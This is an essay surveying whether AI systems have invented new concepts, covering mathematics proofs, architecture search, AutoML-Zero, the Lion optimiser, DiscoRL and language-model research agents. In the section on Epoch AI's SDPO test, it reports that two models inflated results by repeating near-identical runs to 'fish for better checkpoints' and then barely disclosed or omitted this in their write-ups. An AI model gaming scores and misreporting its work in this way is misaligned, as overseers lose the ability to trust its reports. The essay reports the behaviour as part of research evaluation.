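Progress on matrix multiplication was even faster. In August 2026 the best known method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices took about *n* to the power 2.371 steps. OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October, and in late November proved that no method built from the four arithmetic operations can do better. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch writes that he had never considered that somebody might prove 2.25 optimal. He compares the situation to trisecting an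 angle with ruler and compass, which people believed impossible long before they knew how to prove it. The proof about angles had to wait for a new kind of algebra, so the comparison suggests that the matrix proof may also have needed new concepts. But Gasarch does not say what the matrix proof contains, and his surprise at the theorem is weak evidence about its method.

### Fanelli's test

In August 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI said that his company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). His claim is plausible but hard to test. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), by mathematicians who test AI systems on unpublished problems, says that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether a system can produce useful definitions or frameworks.

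Fanelli (2026), in *The Next Fourier Transform*, offers a criterion, though it is one for historians more than for examiners. Fanelli imagines a cost for carrying a way of thinking from one problem to another. Solving a problem changes its status from open to solved. A conceptual revolution changes the costs, and the change has to satisfy three conditions:

- Some costs change by more than a threshold fixed in advance.
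- The changes affect a large enough share of a family of problems, also fixed in advance.
- A broad enough part of the change lasts.

A revolution may also make new problems statable, but Fanelli does not require it.

The model case of a concept that mathematicians use comes from Joseph Fourier's treatment of heat. By the middle of the eighteenth century, mathematicians had several good descriptions of a vibrating string, including Daniel Bernoulli's idea that any vibration is a sum of pure tones, but no reliable way to convert between them. Fourier analysis writes the starting shape as a sum of sine waves and treats the size of each wave as a coordinate. Taking a second derivative then multiplies each coordinate by a number. Each coordinate shrinks at its own rate for heat and oscillates at its own frequency for a string, so the same way of splitting up the starting shape works for both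 problems. Mathematicians can also ask new questions, such as how smooth a shape is, given how quickly its coordinates decrease at higher frequencies. For a string plucked into a triangle, they decrease as 1/*n*².

The test can be tried on VP ≠ VNP with five problems that a complexity theorist might have listed beforehand.

| Problem | Did the proof make it easier to carry methods to or from the permanent problem? |
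|---|---|
| Whether the permanent needs more than polynomially many operations | This is the problem solved |
| Whether a small determinant can express a permanent | No. The answer follows at once, but by an implication already known |
| How fast anyone can multiply matrices | Probably. Strassen developed the asymptotic spectrum to study this problem |
| The same separation for ordinary yes-or-no circuits | No. Fortnow sees no technique for it |
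| P versus NP | No, for the same reason |

By this count, the proof changed one link, which touches two of the five problems, or 40 per cent. Whether that is broad enough depends on the threshold, and Fanelli declines to set a universal one. The share also depends on the family of problems chosen, and would be higher for a list with more algebraic problems. The proof seems to have changed the status of two old questions but little of the structure around them. For example, Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose from 95 to 96 per cent.

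After twelve days, it is too early to tell whether the condition about lasting change is met. Fourier's own work would also have failed it that early, because others took decades to settle the questions it raised about convergence. In *bss-permanent-separations*, samueleverett01 has already posted mostly AI-written proofs that separate further classes of problems for an idealised computer that handles exact real numbers. The proofs go "via the permanent", so they appear to apply the theorem. Applying a theorem is ordinary progress in Fanelli's terms, whereas using its compression step on a problem about something else would begin a change in structure.

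### Whose expertise?

Philosophers also worry about who will be left to use a concept once a machine has produced it. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2025) defines disciplinary creativity as the creative application of a field's own expertise to a problem that its experts value. A solution that does not draw on the field's expertise can still be creative, but not in this sense. Duede argues that computation can both extend and displace disciplinary creativity in mathematics.

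The knot theory work is a clear case of extension, because the network's hint was useful only to people who could turn three numbers into a slope. The Riemann proof is a mixed case, because Alpöge's expertise pointed the search in the right direction and the tools all come from number theory, but the experts now have to learn from the output how their own tools work together. OpenAI's October papers name no human author. Displacement matters more for concepts than for theorems, because anyone can cite a theorem that Lean has checked, but a person or machine has to understand a method to use it on a new problem.

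### Verdict

| Case | Step on the scale | Source of any new concept |
|---|---|---|
| HR | New term, but its best-known one was a rediscovery | The program |
| Knot theory (2021) | New result, and a new term that people defined | Juhász and Lackenby, with a hint from the network |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | New result | None |
| Two-thirds of the zeros | New result | None clearly new, on Ye's evidence |
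| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | New result | None |
| Riemann hypothesis | New result, possibly a new term | Claude, for the long chain of theta lifts |
| VP ≠ VNP | New result | None found so far |
| Matrix multiplication | New result | Unknown |

HR is the only program here that clearly reaches the third step without help, and its concepts are minor. The most useful new concept, the natural slope, came from people. No case reaches the fourth step. The proofs that specialists have been able to analyze contain surprisingly little that is new in kind. The chain of theta lifts is the most likely exception. It would reach the third step if Claude, or another system building on the proof, defined it as a tool in its own right and used it on a different problem.

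## Have automated searches for learning algorithms invented anything new?

Machine learning suits automated search better than most subjects because a computer can test a new method by itself, by training a model with the method and measuring the model's accuracy on examples it has not seen. Machine-learning researchers already scored their methods this way, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on people to devise a score for each mathematical problem.

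Most of these methods concern *neural networks*. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies numbers by adjustable *weights* and adds up the results. To train the network, a computer works out how the error in the output would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change make up the *gradient*, which the computer uses to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

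### Searching for architectures

Neural architecture search automates the choice of layers and the connections between them. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, distinguish three parts of such a method:

- The search space is the set of architectures it may choose from.
- The search method picks the next candidate, for example by evolution, by following a gradient, or at random.
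- The evaluation method estimates how good each candidate is.

The earliest methods trained every candidate fully, which took thousands of days of processor time. Later ones stop weak candidates early or train one large network whose weights all the candidates share.

A whole network has too many parts to search, so most methods search for a small building block, the *cell*, and stack copies of it. In the space that the well-known method DARTS uses for images, a cell receives two inputs and contains four nodes. For each node, the search chooses two earlier results, from the inputs or other nodes, and an operation to apply to each. Li and Talwalkar list seven operations. Four are convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, one replaces each patch with its largest value, one replaces each patch with its average, and one ignores its input.

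The four nodes have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of inputs, which makes 180 ways to connect a cell. Each cell also needs eight operations, with seven options for each, so there are 180 × 7⁸, or about a billion, different cells. A network uses two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image, so the space contains about 10¹⁸ networks. But all of them consist of parts that experts had developed for images, in a repeating pattern that experts chose.

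### How well does random choice do?

Li and Talwalkar compared DARTS with random search in the same space on two tasks. One was sorting the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The other was predicting the next word in a text, scored by *perplexity*, where lower is better.

| Method | Error on images | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
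| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search that stops weak candidates early | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search as the DARTS team had run it | 3.29% | 59.4 |

Of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, DARTS got about 276 wrong and the better random search about 285. Random search had looked much worse in the DARTS paper's own comparison, which tried only 24 random architectures for images. Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping version tried more than 700, using nine days of processor time instead of four.

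DARTS probably keeps a small advantage on images, because the random search with shared weights averaged 2.92 per cent error over six runs. A second run of the random search on text was also worse, at 56.5. Neither method beat the best hand-designed network on text, which scored 54.4. Hand-designed networks also did better on images, though those in this comparison had about 26 million weights, compared with 3.3 million for the DARTS network.

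*Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey, explains why random search is hard to beat. The best of *k* random candidates is, on average, in the top 100/*k* per cent of the search space, so 700 candidates should reach about the top 0.14 per cent. If experts have filled the space with good designs, a more sophisticated method can gain little. The survey also notes that random search does badly in some larger spaces.

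Other studies support this explanation. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) examined ENAS, in which one neural network learns to propose others, and found that the proposing network's internal state held no meaningful information about its proposals. *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) cites a comparison in which the leading methods did about as well as random choice on average. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that many papers never made this comparison.

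Much of the gain therefore came from the people who designed the search space. BACON.6 similarly depended on its user to list the forms of law it could find.

### Starting from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project, removed the expert-designed parts. It represents a learning algorithm as a program with three functions. Setup runs once and prepares the memory. Predict takes an example and produces an answer. Learn also receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. The memory holds single numbers (scalars), lists of numbers (vectors) and grids of numbers (matrices).

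The team chose 65 operations that might be taught in school before calculus, including addition, sines, logarithms, matrix multiplication and random numbers. None of them calculates a gradient, so any program that uses one has to build it from these operations.

Evolution starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, the system deletes the oldest program, picks ten at random and copies the best of them. It then usually changes the copy by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting a whole function, or replacing one argument of an instruction. The test problems are so small that one processor core can check 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

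Real and colleagues count Eurisko among their predecessors, but they did not pursue Lenat's aim of a program that improves itself. Their search edits learning algorithms but never its own rules.

Good programs are rare in this space. On the easiest task, fitting a simple linear formula, about one random program in 10⁷ did better than the standard hand-written method, even after the team had limited the operations and program length to what that method needs. On harder tasks, the figure fell to one in 10¹². A processor core testing 10,000 programs per second would need about three years to test 10¹² programs. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew with difficulty.

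### How evolution found a neural network

To test whether evolution could find a neural network, Real and colleagues used data labelled by a two-layer network with random weights. When all the data came from one such network, evolution copied that network's weights into the program. With 100 networks, each with different weights, copying weights no longer worked, and the programs had to learn.

The program that evolved has a matrix of weights *M* and a vector of weights *w*. For an input *x*, it calculates *Mx*, replaces negative entries with 0 to get a vector *a*, and predicts *w*·*a*. Learn then multiplies the error by a fixed learning rate to get a number *e*, and makes a vector *h* that is 1 wherever *Mx* is positive and 0 elsewhere. It changes the weights as follows:

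- It adds *e*(*w* ∘ *h*)*x*ᵀ to *M*, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
- It adds *eh* to *w*.

The change to *M* exactly matches the one derived with calculus. The change to *w* should be *ea*, so it has the right direction but the wrong size. The evolutionary search had found most of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network, and a good enough approximation of the rest.

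In this experiment, the team gave evolution a lot of help by allowing only the 14 operations that such a network uses and fixing the length of each function. Each instruction in Predict could then take 896 forms, and each one in Learn could take 1,608. With 3 instructions in Predict and 9 in Learn, there were still 896³ × 1,608⁹, or about 5 × 10³⁷, ways to write the two functions, but the search could hardly have led to a very different kind of algorithm.

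### A wider search

The next experiment removed those limits. Predict and Learn could use 58 operations and vary in length, and the task was to distinguish two classes of small photographs. Ten thousand processes ran for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes. The best program classified 84.06 per cent of full-size CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 82.22 per cent for the two-layer network, and was also more accurate on three other image datasets.

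Real and colleagues removed parts of this program one at a time to see which mattered.

| Part of the program | What it does | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Predicts with the sum of the weights from every training step | 4.11 points |
| Bilinear model | Multiplies pairs of input values together, with a weight for each pair | 1.46 points |
| Normalised gradient | Scales every gradient to the same length | 1.20 points |
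| Input noise | Adds random numbers to the input | 0.16 points |

Evolution implemented the averaging in an odd way. Predict ends by replacing the current weights with the running sum, and Learn begins by restoring the current weights. During training the two functions alternate, so Learn undoes each replacement before it has any effect. During testing Learn never runs, so the sum stays in place. This depends on the order in which the researchers' evaluation procedure calls the functions.

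Researchers already knew the main techniques. Averaging dates back at least to the early 1990s, and normalised gradients were a common heuristic.

In a third set of experiments, evolution started from the two-layer network and adapted it to particular difficulties. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, while none of the 30 runs with 800 examples did. This resembles *dropout*, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its examples. With little training time, all 30 runs made the learning rate shrink during training, compared with 3 of 30 runs that had more time. Shrinking the learning rate is also a standard technique.

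The least familiar-looking result came from sorting images into ten classes instead of two. In 24 of 30 runs, the program calculated its learning rate from the average of its own weights, which no run did with two classes. Real and colleagues do not know why this helps. It may be a new idea or a quirk of these small problems, and nobody can tell which until someone explains it or shows that it works elsewhere.

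### Was this better evidence than BACON's?

The wider search still relied on people for a good deal:

- the division into Setup, Predict and Learn, and the rule that only Learn sees the correct answers
- the three data types, with vectors and matrices already the right size for the input
- the 65 operations, one of which turns a vector into 1s and 0s exactly as a two-layer network's gradient requires
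- the tasks and the accuracy score
- the decision to process one example at a time

These choices also meant that the programs could not express some known methods, such as convolution and batch normalisation, which adjusts a network's internal values using several examples at once. The programs had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. People also simplified the winning code and worked out what it did. Some programs contained a calculation that happened to suit the small test problems, and people had to replace it with a constant that an automatic search could tune.

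Even so, AutoML-Zero's rediscoveries are stronger evidence than BACON's. BACON received two columns of data connected by a simple law, which a search over a 49-point grid could have found. AutoML-Zero had to assemble a prediction method and a matching learning method from general-purpose operations, in a space where random search failed. It did not receive a neural network or a gradient, whereas BACON.4 received the sines. The neural-network experiment is weaker evidence than the wider search because its builders chose the parts based on the known solution.

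Both programs showed that search can reach a known idea when a score rewards each step towards it. Every useful part of a learning algorithm raises accuracy a little, so evolution could keep it and build on it, but few scientific ideas have such a convenient measure of partial success.

### Lion

Three years later, a similar search produced an *optimiser* that people use. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the standard one was AdamW. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave its search much more to work with than AutoML-Zero had. The gradient was an input, the programs could use 45 mathematical functions, and evolution began with AdamW.

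Good programs were still rare. The best of the more than 2 million random programs the team tried was clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution also did much better than a search that could only adjust AdamW's constants, even with four times as much computing for that search. The gain therefore came from changing the rule rather than tuning its constants. Eurisko's fleet contest had no such control experiment.

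AdamW keeps two running averages, one of the gradient (the *momentum*, *m*) and one of its square (*v*), and changes each weight in proportion to *m*/√*v*. The evolved program calculated *m*/√(*m*²) instead. This is always 1 or −1, so only the sign of the momentum matters and every weight moves by the same amount. After simplification by the team, the new rule, Lion, takes a gradient *g* and does this:

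1. It finds the sign of 0.9*m* + 0.1*g* and moves the weight one fixed step in the opposite direction.
2. It replaces *m* with 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*.

Suppose *m* is 1 and an unusual gradient of −20 arrives. The first sum is −1.1, so this step reverses direction. But *m* falls only to 0.79, so the long-term direction does not change. AdamW's momentum normally averages gradients over a period about one tenth as long.

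The evolved code was messier than Lion. It contained an arcsine and a limit on the gradient's size, which the team removed because they made no difference, and a hyperbolic cosine whose result it never used. It also updated its memory in two steps equivalent to a single average with a factor of 0.997, where Lion uses 0.99. The search used about 3,000 days of specialised processor time. Because programs that did well on tiny tasks often failed on larger ones, the team tested candidates on progressively bigger models before choosing one.

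Lion raised the accuracy of a common image model from 75.48 to 77.44 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On a set of 300 million internal Google images, it matched AdamW with a third to a fifth of the computing. It also needs less memory than AdamW, because it stores one average instead of two. Google used it in production to predict clicks on search advertisements.

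The results for language models were weaker. Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity between Lion and the standard optimiser for models of up to 7.5 billion weights, trained on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Lion scored slightly higher on language tasks, but they consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

Lion's closest predecessor, signSGD (2018), also used only signs. Lion differs by using one average to choose the step and another to track past gradients. This difference is small but it matters, because when Lion's team used a single average for both purposes, the result did worse than AdamW and four other hand-designed optimisers. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced a sign-based method, though one that kept more of AdamW, so the idea seems easy to reach from AdamW.

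### What came after Lion

Researchers now routinely compare Lion with hand-designed optimisers. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) includes it among twelve optimisers. But Muon, one of the strongest recent rivals to AdamW, is hand-designed. Lion makes every entry of an update the same size, and Muon does something similar for a whole matrix by making the update about equally strong in every direction.

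*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same result. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal amounts of data, but that AdamW was ahead on small language models given equal training time, because Muon's calculations take longer.

The search that produced Lion may have missed optimisers such as Muon. Chen and colleagues say that their search space was biased towards familiar optimisers and lacked the functions for advanced second-order ones, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* classes Muon as second-order. More computing would not have helped if the better optimiser was outside the space.

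### A learned rule for learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. Most algorithms have it predict *value*, the total reward it can expect from a situation. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, trains each prediction towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next situation, with that value slightly reduced because it lies in the future. If the reward is 1, the next value is 10 and the reduction is 1 per cent, the target is 10.9.

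In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a program could discover an alternative to value functions, which people invented. Members of that group published a much stronger system, DiscoRL, in *Nature* in 2025, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *disco rl*. DiscoRL's learning rule is a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent to learn from.

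The learning rule starts out random. Many agents then use it to learn different games, and the system calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected their rewards. It adjusts the rule accordingly and repeats the process, in effect using gradient descent to improve a learning algorithm.

The agents also make extra predictions that have no preset meaning. The rule determines what they learn to predict, so a useful new concept could in principle appear there. Oh and colleagues report that some of these predictions came to anticipate large rewards and how undecided the agent would later be, which they call "novel semantics". DiscoRL's agents still estimate value alongside these predictions.

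The team discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on a wider set of 103 environments. Both could train new agents in games not used in the discovery. According to Oh and colleagues, the rule outperformed or matched the best existing algorithms on a range of benchmarks and improved as the number and variety of training games grew.

### Independent tests of Disco103

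Small-scale independent tests have been less favourable. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained five small agents per game with each of three methods for 4 million steps.

| Game | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

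DQN beat Disco103 in four of the six games. This does not contradict the published results, because Disco103 came from larger agents that learned from images for at least 20 million steps. But a rule that needs such conditions to win is less general than the phrase "a better learning algorithm" suggests.

Gaspard discovered his own rule, GREMLIN, with DiscoRL's method, but he replaced the games that people had designed with random neural networks, which determined how the situation changed and which actions earned rewards. The rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including the six in the table. It is a weak rule, but it shows that a program can generate some of the experience that people used to supply.

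*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines Disco103, a learning rule that keeps an internal memory while an agent learns. Agents using the rule could learn a simple catching game when the rewards were anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. When Luo kept resetting the memory, the rule could no longer handle rewards below their normal size. Nobody had programmed this ability into the rule, though people had designed other ways to handle rewards of different sizes.

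Luo also found that Disco103 recovered much better than DQN when he reversed the controls of the catching game. This was because DQN was learning from a larger store of past experience, much of which was now misleading. When both had stores of the same size, DQN recovered slightly better. Results on other tests were mixed, with Disco103 ahead in one game without breaks and DQN ahead in another.

### Language models as the source of mutations

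Several searches in 2026 replaced random changes with suggestions from language models, much as AlphaEvolve does. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the model could change only the learning rule, while the agent's network and optimiser stayed fixed, so any gain had to come from the rule.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports larger gains. Its evolved algorithms beat SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on all 17 tasks in its main comparison, with a median improvement of 39.8 per cent. But the comparison used the team's own version of SAC, and the gains varied widely. One walking robot improved by 1.4 per cent, while the score on an object-pushing task rose from 5 to 1,825, with a spread between runs as large as the new score.

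As with physics equations, the language models may be recalling published work, and a higher score cannot show whether they are. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, also report a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

### Verdict

Architecture search reaches the second step because it found new designs, though randomly combining the same parts would have produced others nearly as good. AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered known techniques, but its best program as a whole was probably new, which also puts it on the second step. Lion is a stronger case because it was new, worked on large models and went into commercial use.

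None of these three reaches the third step, partly because of how their builders set up the search. A program like Lion's would create a term by defining a function and reusing it. Chen and colleagues tried allowing this, saw no improvement and left it out. AutoML-Zero did not allow it either.

DiscoRL reaches the third step, with reservations. Its rule gave meaning to predictions that had none, and new agents use those predictions in games that were not used to discover the rule. The variables that Chen, Huang and colleagues extracted from videos of pendulums did not transfer in this way. But people can describe DiscoRL's predictions only roughly, and no other algorithm uses them yet.

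No system here reaches the fourth step. DiscoRL came closest to changing how researchers describe learning. However, people supplied the idea of an agent that adjusts its predictions towards targets to earn more reward, and DiscoRL found a better way to choose those targets.

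## Do language-model research agents propose new frameworks?

People chose 65 operations for AutoML-Zero and 45 functions for the search that found Lion. Nobody writes such a list for a *research agent*, a program that uses a language model to plan a project, search the literature, write and run code, and report the results. The agent takes its vocabulary from the model's training text, which already includes BACON's laws and AM's primes. It can also write new programs and define new quantities. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) contrasts this with systems like BACON, for which people formulated all the rules. With the newest agents, people may only need to set the objective, write the prompt and supervise.

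Language-model agents therefore avoid an obstacle that stopped the earlier programs. The toy program in the opening section could not find the gas law because it could not add a constant, but an agent can write that line of code itself. New concepts are harder to recognise, however, because the agent's builders have in effect supplied it with most of what people have published, so a definition that looks like the agent's own may come from an obscure paper.

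Reading can still lead to new hypotheses. King recalls how Don Swanson connected two sets of papers in 1986. One linked fish oil to thinner blood, and the other linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation. No paper had connected the oil with the syndrome. Swanson's hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's was a clear case of combinational creativity, and agents can look for such links in far more papers than a person could read.

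### One turn of the loop

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, automates computational research from the idea to a simulated peer review. One turn of such a loop goes roughly like this:

1. A person names a topic, and the model writes several ideas for experiments.
2. The agent searches for papers that have already tried these ideas, and drops or changes the ones that are not new.
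3. It writes code for an experiment, runs it, reads the error messages and corrects the code until it has results.
4. It writes a paper with graphs and references.
5. A language model reviews the paper as a conference referee would, and the agent revises the paper or goes back to an earlier step.

Other systems divide the work among several agents. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent proposes models, another looks for inconsistencies, a third tests predictions against data, and a controller coordinates them. Google's Co-Scientist has its agents debate and rank hypotheses.

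The reviewing model acts as the loop's evaluation function, and it has usually learned from much the same literature as the model that generated the idea. Jimenez and colleagues warn that AI systems that judge papers and grant proposals may favor work that resembles past work. This bias would most disadvantage new frameworks, because they contradict assumptions common in the literature.

### What the agents have found

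The first version of The AI Scientist started from code that people had prepared, but the second version does not need it. The developers submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, whose referees did not know who had written them. One paper, which reported that a method for improving neural networks had not worked, scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand.

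Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a paper's acceptance is weak evidence of its quality. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

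Microbiologists at Imperial College London ran the best-known test of Co-Scientist. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria had spread to so many species, a question they had answered but not published. Co-Scientist's leading hypothesis matched theirs, that the DNA takes tails from many different viruses. However, the group had already shown in a 2023 paper that these pieces of DNA take virus tails, so the system had to extend a published idea. On the scale, this is a rediscovery of something unpublished. Google's team also asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some of its suggestions stopped cancer cells from growing in the laboratory.

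FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, developed Robin. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, worked on cells in a dish. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a possible new drug target. Nobody had suggested ripasudil for this disease before, but a test on cells does not show that it would work in patients.

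Robin's hypotheses are richer than those of the robot scientist Eve because they include a reason why a drug should work, but they still use terms that every cell biologist knows. In a similar example from physics, some of Jimenez's colleagues asked Denario, a system they had built, for the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity stable. Denario found them, but the question had already specified what kind of thing to look for.

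### Trying to match one human invention

A more direct test is whether an agent can invent something as good as a recent human invention it has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The human invention was SDPO, a training method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

Reinforcement learning for code usually gives a language model only one score per attempt. If the model writes a program that crashes because it divides by zero, the score is 0, which does not indicate what part of the program was wrong. The usual methods ignore the error message from the crash. SDPO shows the model this message, checks how it changes the words and symbols the model would have chosen, and trains the model to make the new choices without the message. The model thus acts as its own teacher and gets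 a correction for each part of the program.

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen SDPO.

Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. It apparently did so by copying older methods. A more generous assessment gives 35 per cent, but Sol's method also made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

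Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method will usually beat a single run of an equally useless one. The models' reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

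Newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still scored lower than SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on part of SDPO, though its write-up did not mention SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

These failures suggest that part of the problem is carrying out an idea, so the 15 per cent reflects more than the quality of Sol's ideas. The study also tested only one invention, SDPO, which is a clever use of existing tools but far from a new framework. Matching it would have put the models on the second step.

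### Two questions with no answer online

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model for tables of data, is given data unlike its training data. An author of each paper graded the agent's result.

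Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional money for processors, and web access. It could also get reviews from other AI systems.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

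Both papers' overall scores mean rejection. Originality was one paper's highest mark and tied for highest on the other, so a lack of new ideas was not the agents' worst weakness. The graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to ideas they themselves had early on. The agents also did all the engineering themselves, though 9 of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors.

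Both agents stopped exploring soon after their first ideas failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

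AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough, often for the same reasons the graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both still had more than half of their $3,000. Neither asked whether its question should be reformulated, as a person might have. That would have been a small version of what a new framework requires.

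Some of Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The assignment may have contributed, since it required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had nothing to publish.

The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas the first agent had mostly made artificial changes. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and also contributed nothing new.

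The study used only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, but they disclose this, and other experts can check part of the evidence, such as the graders' full reviews. The study doesn't cover the strongest models. The team could not test Fable 5 fairly because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

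### When there is a score to improve

Agents do better on tasks with a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an existing program. Fable added new ideas of its own to a more advanced program, including changes to how it summarises parts of an image and uses the processor. This shows that newer models can do more than adjust settings.

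Prime Intellect ran a similar experiment with Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to think of new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on other people's solutions online, so this time the company cut off their internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled published ones.

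Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a November 2026 benchmark, removes some of this help by having agents design their own experiments and measures of success. It reports that all five models tested fell below the target on its 25 research tasks, with 12 hours for each attempt.

Anthropic draws a similar boundary, saying that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

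### Asking for special relativity

None of these experiments requires a new framework, but the historical-cutoff test from the opening section does. In its 1905 version, the model has to find special relativity.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a puzzle about the ether, the medium through which physicists believed both light and the Earth moved. If light travels through the ether at speed *c* and the Earth at speed *v*, light sent a distance *L* along the Earth's direction of motion and back should take 2*Lc*/(*c*² − *v*²). Light sent the same distance across that direction and back should take 2*L*/√(*c*² − *v*²), which is slightly less. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for this difference and did not find it.

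Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which makes light's round-trip times along the two arms of the Michelson–Morley interferometer equal. Albert Einstein dropped the ether. In his theory, light has the same speed for every observer, and observers who move relative to one another disagree about lengths and times.

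Both theories predict the result of the 1887 experiment, so the data alone could not lead a model from one to the other. By 1904 Lorentz had published essentially the same equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's. A model with a 1905 cutoff could reproduce them without changing its framework. To pass, it would have to treat time as depending on the observer, and then pose a question that made no sense before, such as whether two distant events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for another.

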